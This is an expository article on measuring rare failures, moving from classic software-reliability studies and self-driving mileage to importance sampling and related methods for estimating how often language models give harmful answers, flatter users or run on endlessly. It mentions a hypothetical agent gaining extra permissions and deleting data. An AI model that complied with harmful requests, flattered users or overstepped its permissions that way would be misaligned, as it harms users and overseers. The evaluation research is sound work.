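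Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. If the versions had failed independently at the rates measured, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

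About half the faults occurred in more than one version, and these were generally more obscure than the others. One version used the wrong index for a list, a slip any programmer might make anywhere. But four programmers independently compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may catch individual slips and leave the misconceptions that programmers share. If so, the faults that remain after testing are rarer and more alike across versions.

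The students were mostly inexperienced and their programs were short, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to industrial software. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed that versions do not fail independently.

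Versions can fail together even if their programmers share no misconceptions. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that another version may fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and none fails on easy inputs. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

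Extra versions do improve reliability, but nobody can tell by how much without testing for joint failures, which are too rare for practical tests to reveal. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Cost used to be the other obstacle, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models write programs cheaply. Joint failures are still hard to measure, however, and extra versions help less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

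### Predicting from a clean record

The rule of three puts a limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much longer a program that has run for $t$ hours without failing is likely to keep running, which is closer to what a user wants to know. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them as evidence arrives.

Suppose the program has a constant but unknown failure rate $r$, so it runs for $t$ hours without failing with probability $e^{-rt}$. An observer who knows nothing might treat every value of $r$ as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, each value becomes plausible in proportion to $e^{-rt}$, and scaling these weights so that they add up to one gives the distribution $t\,e^{-rt}$. The chance of surviving a further $u$ hours is the average of $e^{-ru}$ over this distribution:

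$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ru}\, t\,e^{-rt}\, dr = \frac{t}{t+u}.$$

When $u = t$, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. To have even odds of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

A flat distribution treats a rate between one and two failures per hour as no more likely than one between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that this is unrealistic, so they also work backwards. They calculate what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must start out 45.8% sure that it will, so the test adds only about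 four percentage points.

That confidence could come from the developer's record, but records are short. If an observer starts with no opinion of a development method and it succeeds in all $n$ projects, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and that somebody has established that those ten were ultra-reliable.

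Repairs weaken the evidence further. Littlewood points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm it does. For critical systems, he therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last change. An AI developer who applied this rule would restart the count at every model update.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintained that their basic argument still held after two decades. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than before, but the doubt shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the *test oracle*, the software counterpart of a grader, could be trusted. They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, though other writers had often credited them with one,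 such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

Some systems can be tested millions of times in minutes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores would need less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in a million. Checking the outputs took most of the time, since the program under test could run about a million cases a second alone.

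Ashmore's example was a small control algorithm whose outputs could be checked automatically. He suggests that when earlier inputs affect later behaviour, testing is measured in hours instead of single inputs, and 4.61 million hours of testing is barely plausible. He still thinks rough figures are worth having. Engineers who can't measure software reliability sometimes enter an absurdly low failure rate, such as $10^{-31}$, into their safety calculations, and may then put their effort into improving the wrong component.

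Nuclear engineers have demonstrated moderate reliability in practice. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British power station, has to act only when the reactor needs shutting down, so each demand can serve as one test. Littlewood cites a test of the software large enough for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts who had weighed the earlier evidence concluded that it supported a rate of only 1 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 originally required. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

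Sizewell also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup, which suggests a way to support stronger claims. If the backup is simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that it probably contains no design faults at all. Suppose the main software fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. Littlewood then assumes the worst, namely that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main software does. The whole system fails with probability

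$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

This requires only that the main software's failures be independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to believe than the claim that two complicated programs fail on different inputs. But the approach is of little use where no simple device can do the job, and no simple program can check an essay or a medical summary for every mistake.

### A few faults cause most failures

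Individual faults cause failures at very different rates, which a total failure rate does not show. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of faults in nine large software products. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), he used problems that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. Adams estimated how often each fault would cause a failure on one continuously running machine and sorted the faults into eight classes by that rate. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years.

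The table uses the figures for the first product, which Littlewood reprints. Each class's share of failures is its share of faults divided by its time between failures, scaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The last column gives the chance that a fault causes no failure in five years on one machine.

| Time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures | Chance of no failure in five years |
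|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% | 99.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% | 99% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% | 97% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% | 90% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% | 73% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% | 37% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% | 4% |

The two most frequent classes contain only 1.9% of the faults but cause about 66% of the failures. The rarest class contains a third of the faults and causes less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin takes Adams's result to mean that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but the third that testing would miss is a third of the faults, not of the failures.

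Testing removes the frequent faults first because they cause failures soonest. If the first product ran for five years on one machine and engineers perfectly repaired every fault that appeared, they would remove only about 3% of the faults, but the failure rate would fall by 60%. A second five years would remove another 11% of the original failure rate. Each year of testing finds fewer faults than the last, and those faults cause failures less often.

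Littlewood and Strigini give a real example of these diminishing returns, from the debugging of a military-style command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of running and 40 failures, the average time to the next failure, as estimated by a growth model, was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold.

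As a program improves, the faults that remain are harder to find. Users still benefit from the repairs because they experience fewer failures, unless new faults, more harmful failures or heavier use cancel the gain. With enough users, even very rare faults appear regularly. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about twice a year across 10,000 machines.

Adams's figures come from problems that customers noticed, so they probably undercount faults whose wrong results looked right. They are also decades-old estimates for nine products from one company. But in all nine, a few faults caused a large share of the failures, which is why counting the faults found in testing can mislead. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) covers two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later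 had almost none in operation. Some modules may have seemed clean before release only because nobody had tested them properly. Fenton and Neil could not confirm this because the developers had not recorded how much testing each module received.

### How much risk repaired software can retain

If frequent faults disappear early and rare ones do little damage, the risk that survives testing should have a limit. Bishop and Bloomfield found such a limit in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996) and give the derivation in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

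Take a fault that causes failures at rate $r$, and suppose engineers repair it perfectly as soon as it appears. It survives $t$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-rt}$. If it survives, it contributes $r$ to the later failure rate, and otherwise it contributes nothing, so its expected contribution is

$$r\,e^{-rt}.$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $e^{-rt}(1 - rt)$, which is zero when $r = 1/t$. The worst possible fault is therefore one that appears on average once in the length of the test. A much more frequent fault will almost certainly have gone, and a much rarer one will seldom cause trouble. Substituting $r = 1/t$ gives a maximum of

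$$\frac{1}{et},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. If a program starts with $N$ faults and no two of them fail on the same input, their contributions add up to at most

$$\frac{N}{et}.$$

For example, after running for 10,000 hours, a program that started with 100 faults has an expected failure rate of at most $100/(2.718 \times 10{,}000)$, or about one failure per 272 hours. This limit holds regardless of how frequent each fault is or which ones the test found. The real rate will usually be much lower, because the limit is reached only if all 100 faults have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

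The limit is an average, so an individual program can do worse. A single fault with the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the program fails at rate $1/t$, almost three times the limit. Butler and Finelli's conclusion also still holds under this formula, because bringing the limit for just one fault down to one failure per billion hours takes about 368 million hours of testing, or 42,000 years.

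Plausible errors raise the limit. Suppose users or testers notice only a share $s$ of the failures that a fault causes. The fault then escapes repair with probability $e^{-srt}$, and the same steps give a limit of

$$\frac{N}{set}.$$

If people notice one failure in ten, the limit is ten times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield reach the same result for a fault that has to fail several times before engineers can correct it. In the worst case, the remaining faults also fail more often, with an average gap between failures of $st$ instead of $t$. Testing removes faults according to how often people notice their failures, so a fault that fails often can still survive if its failures look like correct output.

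The number of faults matters as much as the length of the test. If a program has exactly one fault and has run for $t$ hours, with engineers repairing the fault if it appeared, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is at least 75%. The program fails in the second period only if the fault stays hidden in the first and appears in the second. If $x$ is the chance that the fault stays hidden for $t$ hours, the probability of this is $x(1-x)$, which can't exceed a quarter. In the comparable case of a test without failures, Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer gives only even odds of surviving another $t$ hours. If there is a 10% chance that the program has a fault at all, its chance of surviving another $t$ hours rises to at least 97.5%, and its chance of never failing again is at least 90%. Good evidence that a program has no faults can therefore increase confidence in it far more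 than a longer test.

### Self-driving cars and the heavy tail

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula needs a value for $N$, the number of faults in the program. An engineer may be able to estimate this for a control program, but a self-driving car meets an open-ended variety of situations on public roads and can mishandle any of them. Self-driving cars have become the standard modern example of how hard it is to test for rare failures.

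In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than just put an upper limit on it, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years.

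Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that test-driving a car and fixing the failures found may never make it safe enough if the surprises it meets have a heavy-tailed distribution. Two hypothetical cars that each fail once per million miles show why. The first has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per 10 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Their developers drive each car 100 million miles, see about 100 failures in each, and repair every kind they see.

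For the first car, the chance that a given kind of failure never appears is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the repairs almost certainly eliminate all ten kinds. For the second car, nearly all of the 100 failures are of different kinds, so the developer repairs about 100 kinds out of 100,000 and the failure rate falls by 0.1%. The cars had the same failure rate before the repairs, and both developers fixed everything that went wrong. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish them, because nearly every failure of the second car is of a kind seen only once. Koopman's remedy is to make cars recognise unfamiliar situations, so that they can respond cautiously to surprises nobody has listed.

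A heavy tail makes repairs less effective, but developers can still measure the total failure rate. If a finished car drives 275 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate is the same whether it has ten possible kinds of failure or 100,000. Commercial fleets now drive enough to make such measurement practical. By September 2025 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had reported 127 million miles with no human driver. With no deaths, that distance would put the upper limit at about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers.

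The record includes one death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The robotaxi was not to blame, but the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so a fair comparison has to include this one too. With one death, the distance needed to show that robotaxis match human drivers rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two to about 578 million.

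The same mileage provides much more evidence about less severe crashes, because they are far more common. Waymo calculated that its rate of serious-injury crashes was about 90% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about deaths, since the rare situations that kill people may differ from those that only injure them.

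The miles also come from many versions of the software. Under Littlewood's strict rule for critical systems, only miles driven since the latest update would count, so the total would stay small. Adding all the miles together is reasonable if updates seldom make the cars worse, but the developer then needs evidence of that too. Earlier miles can also be poor evidence when a developer expands to a new city. Millions of miles in Phoenix include very little snow, so they provide almost no evidence of how often the same car would fail in a Minneapolis winter.

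## Measuring rare failures in language models by sampling where they cluster

The test counts and mileages so far are huge because testers draw inputs at random, and almost every random input passes. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer tests when testers have some idea of where the failures are. They test those areas more often, then give each failure there less weight to correct for the extra sampling. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) lists importance sampling among the methods that reliability engineers use when ordinary simulation would take too many runs.

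### How the reweighting works

Let $P(x)$ be the share of use that consists of input $x$, and $Q(x)$ its share of the tests. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ tests, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

If testers try an input 100 times as often as users do, a failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

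Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and all the failures lie within a recognisable 1% of inputs. Inside that 1%, the failure rate is 1 in 100, so testers who draw 300 inputs from it can expect about three failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01, the region's share of all inputs, gives an overall estimate of $3 \times 0.01 / 300$, or 1 in 10,000. With random inputs, they would need about 30,000 tests to expect three failures. If none of the 300 tests fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate inside the region, and therefore about 0.01% overall. Random testing would again need about 30,000 tests, all clean, to give the same overall bound.

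If the failures were spread evenly, inputs in that 1% would fail no more often than any others. The 300 tests would probably find nothing, and the testers would still need 30,000. A rare error therefore takes fewer tests to measure when testers can predict where it will occur. Model A's errors all fell within 5% of inputs, so testing only those inputs takes a twentieth as many tests as random sampling. Model B's errors were scattered across all inputs, so testers can't reduce the number of tests this way.

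Sampling where errors cluster also reduces the proportion of flags that are false alarms. Suppose a grader catches half the errors and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 correct outputs. When the error rate is 1 in 10,000, the grader raises about 20 false alarms for each error caught. In the 1% of inputs where the error rate is 1 in 100, the same grader raises about one false alarm for every five errors caught.

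All this assumes that nothing fails outside the chosen region, since testers who draw no inputs from elsewhere will never see a failure there. The usual safeguard is *defensive sampling*, which takes some of the tests from the ordinary mix of inputs. It keeps the estimate correct on average, but a single run, which is all most developers will do, can still mislead. Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs fail inside the region and another 1 in 10,000 fail outside it, so the true error rate is 2 in 10,000. The testers run 1,000 tests and take 100 of them from the ordinary mix. Those 100 have only about a 1% chance of including an outside failure. In 99 runs out of 100, the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining run, the outside failure has a weight of 10, because testers tried such inputs a tenth as often as users do, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, fifty times too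 high.

### Learning where the failures are

Testers seldom know in advance where failures cluster. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned this from the failures it found. They took nine templates for school maths problems and made about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Three fairly small language models answered them: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and it failed if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

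The failures clustered strongly around particular numbers, while details such as people's names made little difference. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from variants where the ratio had a 1 for the cups of water. This often led the model to convert needlessly between cups and teaspoons. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from variants with the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came from variants with a field of 35 units.

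To find such clusters without running every variant, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, which adjusts the sampling in rounds:

1. Start by choosing each name and number at random, with every value equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by $P/Q$, which corrects for how the current sampler chose it.
4. For each parameter, such as the size of the field, calculate what share of the weighted failures had each value.
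5. Move the sampler a tenth of the way towards those shares, and draw the next batch.

After ten rounds, the researchers mixed the learned sampler with the original distribution, as in defensive sampling, and estimated the error rate from weighted failures. The field in the fruit problem has nine possible sizes, so the sampler initially chooses 35 about 11% of the time. If 81% of the weighted failures in every round involve 35, the chance of choosing it rises to 18% after one round and 57% after ten. Updating the sampler in small steps keeps one unlucky batch from misdirecting all the later tests.

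Counting the tests used for learning, the reduction in testing ranged from none to a factor of 156, and most reductions exceeded a factor of two. This made it practical to compare models that all look nearly perfect. On one template where every model was more than 99.9% accurate, Qwen's error rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss's was 0.025%.

### Fewer errors, more tightly clustered

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of votes. Extra votes lowered the error rate, and in most cases they made the remaining errors more clustered and increased the savings.

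| Model and problem | Votes | Error rate | Reduction in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fish lengths | 4 → 16 | 0.150% → 0.061% | 3.7 → 16.4 times |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 4 → 16 | 0.295% → 0.020% | 2.2 → 6.9 times |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 8 → 24 | 0.142% → 0.034% | 2.9 → 4.5 times |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 → 16 | 0.870% → 0.095% | 1.1 → 156 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 4 → 16 | 5.5% → 2.6% | 1.1 → 1.0 times |

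Failures clustered most tightly in the fruit problem. With the most votes, nearly all of Gemini's remaining failures there involved a single multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in only 1 of every 540 variants. The popcorn problem is an exception because Gemini still failed on 2.6% of its variants, and those failures were spread too widely for importance sampling to help.

Voting has this effect because it removes most errors that a model makes only occasionally but keeps those it makes consistently. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time on a hard 1% of inputs, and 10% of the time on the rest. If it answers once, it is wrong 10.8% of the time, and only 8% of its errors fall on the hard inputs. If it instead answers five times and the majority answer is used, its error rate falls to 0.9% on the easy inputs and rises to 99% on the hard ones, assuming its wrong answers to each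 input are the same. Overall, it is now wrong only 1.8% of the time, but 54% of its errors fall on the hard inputs.

This result is direct evidence against the general claim that rarer errors are harder to oversee, because the system made fewer errors and those that remained were easier to locate and took less work to measure. However, asking the model the same question again becomes a less useful check, because the errors that remain after a vote are the ones the model tends to repeat.

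The result also covers only one way of reducing errors, voting, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A newly trained model might fail in quite different places, so evidence on whether errors become less predictable as models improve has to come from other studies. Kim and colleagues' problems were also unusually easy to sample and grade. Every input was a list of labelled values that a sampler could adjust, unlike real requests to a chatbot. A formula gave the right answer, so no plausible error could get past the grader.

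The rarest failures are missing from the evidence too. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because the model had not failed on any of the 100,000 variants. They expect that clusters might appear with more testing, but they haven't shown this. "Five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% reliability, or an error rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate they measured was 0.017%.

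The cross-entropy method has trouble with rare failures because it uses the failures it finds to adjust its sampler. If a round finds none, the sampler doesn't change. With 1,000 tests per round, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing within ten rounds. Otherwise, the testers have run 10,000 ordinary random tests.

### Rare answers to a single query

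A language model can also fail at random on an input it usually handles well. Chatbots normally choose each *token*, a word or piece of a word, partly by chance, so the same query can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

Most safety tests sample one or a few answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers per query. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, they generated one answer to each query by always choosing the most likely next token.

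| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one most-likely answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo failed on 1 of 313 queries when it answered each query once, but after 10,000 answers per query it had failed at least once on 56 of them. More sampling also changed which models looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more queries after 1,000 samples per query.

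The 74% in the right-hand column can include harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B rarely complies with, because a query with an elicitation probability of only 3 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how many people make the request.

False alarms could also inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But the same judge flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of Olmo's queries, which rules out a false-alarm rate that high on Olmo's answers. Unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, most of Llama's 74% is probably real.

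Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of each model that produces harmful answers more often, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion under the original and one in a million under the copy, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The copy has to resemble the original as well as fail more often. If it fails in ways the original hardly ever would, nearly all its failures have tiny weights and the estimate depends on the few that don't. Angell and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method to choose among many versions of the copy.

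The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate an elicitation probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts in response to innocent queries. It saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

The estimates are largely unchecked for probabilities below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. They report some probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm.

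They also found that these probabilities depend heavily on wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. In one case, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rephrasing. So a precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the risk from similar queries. The failures are also less predictable than those on the maths templates, where testers could name the values that caused them. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, a method that needs to be judged against what happens after release.

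### Reaching a severe failure in stages

Angell and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial systems usually don't have. *Subset simulation*, another method from reliability engineering, needs only inputs and outputs. It breaks a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly common. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

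$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

An event that requires three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and testers can estimate each step's probability with a modest number of tests.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this in a framework they call RARETRAP. They looked for two failures that waste computing power, answers that run on for 20,000 tokens or more and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort shows how the stages work. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the response still reached 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000. The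 longest tenth of these reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the set after that, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.0335\%.$$

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced only one such response on average, too few for a useful estimate.

The tests covered ten openly available models, as well as Sonnet and GPT-5.4. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly all of its overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no answer.

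These percentages are almost no guide to ordinary use, because nobody writes prompts like the ones in the tests. Eshra and colleagues built each prompt by turning random numbers into about 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Prompts built this way have exactly known probabilities, which the method requires, but the safety filter of Sonnet's provider blocked 73% of the initial ones. Results also depended heavily on the choice of vocabulary. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, and on 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is after release. Researchers can still use the figures to rank models on the same artificial prompts. With one shared vocabulary, the rate of overlong answers ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the ten openly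 available models.

The researchers compared the estimates with ordinary random sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed within the margin of error. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Responses with tied scores can also bias the result.

The larger restriction is that subset simulation needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. Response length is ideal because a 20,000-token answer is an extreme version of an 8,000-token one. Many failures have no intermediate stages for a score to measure. Ladkin and Littlewood's software stops working when one particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode, but it behaves perfectly on every other combination. A medical summary with one wrong digit in a dose may be no closer to failure, by any obvious score, than a summary with no mistakes.

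### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

Even if testers can describe a failure, they may not have an example of it. The cross-entropy method relies on failures found in earlier rounds, and Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to build their altered copies. For the rarest events, finding an example is the problem testers are trying to solve.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training the altered copy on a substitute signal that is related to the failure and can be measured in every answer. If the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues any delete command. The training rewards the copy for raising the signal and penalises it for drifting too far from the original model. Testers then sample from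 the copy and reweight as before. The signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly because it only guides the search.

They tested this on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular token appearing somewhere in a short passage. Such an event is not a realistic failure, but its true probability can be calculated because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. Testers can add up the chance of the target token first appearing at each step, even in passages where it never appears. Angell and colleagues, and Eshra and colleagues, could check their estimates against reliable values only for much more common events.

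For 50-token passages and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Yang and colleagues needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was more than 800 times as efficient on average. The advantage shrinks quickly for more common or more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, the method was at most 35 times as efficient overall, and for an event with a probability of about 1 in 400, ordinary sampling was nearly 60 times as efficient as the method.

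### Failures that steered tests miss

Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, one with a probability of 1 in a million and the other 9 in a million, for a total of 1 in 100,000. Training makes the altered copy produce the rarer kind 10% of the time and doesn't change how often it produces the more common kind. In 1,000 samples, testers see about 100 failures of the rarer kind, each with a weight of 1 in 100,000, and there is a 99% chance that they see none of the other kind. They then estimate the total at 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. The results look sound because there are plenty of failures, the weights are equal, and another run would most likely give a similar estimate.

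Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights testers observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Their penalty for drifting stops the copy from concentrating too much on a few kinds of failure, but it can't restore a kind that the substitute signal misses. The cross-entropy method has the same weakness when its early rounds find only one cluster, as does subset simulation when its early stages lead away from another route to the same failure.

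If steered sampling misses every kind of failure, its estimate of the failure rate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that methods which search for triggering inputs often produce this result for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A zero from steered sampling is more dangerous than a clean record from random tests, which still supports an upper limit on the failure rate by the rule of three. The usual margin of error for a weighted estimate depends on how much the weighted results vary, so it is also zero when they are all zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for catastrophic risks.

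In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. Their program generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. It continues each copy separately and divides the answer's weight among its copies. It also drops some of the less promising answers and passes their weight to similar ones. The estimate is correct on average even if the program is bad at identifying promising answers, but individual estimates are then less accurate, because the program drops many of the answers that would have failed. Testers can reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of the failure.

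The grader can also bias a steered search, because a sampler that learns from failures moves towards the ones the grader records. If the grader often misses plausible errors, and these cluster in different inputs from obvious errors, each round sends more tests to the inputs with obvious errors and fewer to those with plausible ones. The final estimate may then be precise for errors that users would have noticed anyway, but contain almost no information about the rest.

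Only ordinary random tests protect against kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a developer with a budget of 10,000 tests uses 9,000 to measure one known kind of failure and estimates its rate at 1 in a million. If the other 1,000 tests are random and all pass, the rate of any other kind of failure that the grader can recognise could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher.

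## How well tests before release predicted failures in use

A developer who has run 1,000 tests wants to predict what will happen over the next 100 million uses. Researchers have checked such predictions against much larger samples of similar inputs and against what systems did after release.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail treats all passes alike, although some queries came much closer to a harmful answer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses. They look at how fast the highest elicitation probabilities climb as the number of queries grows:

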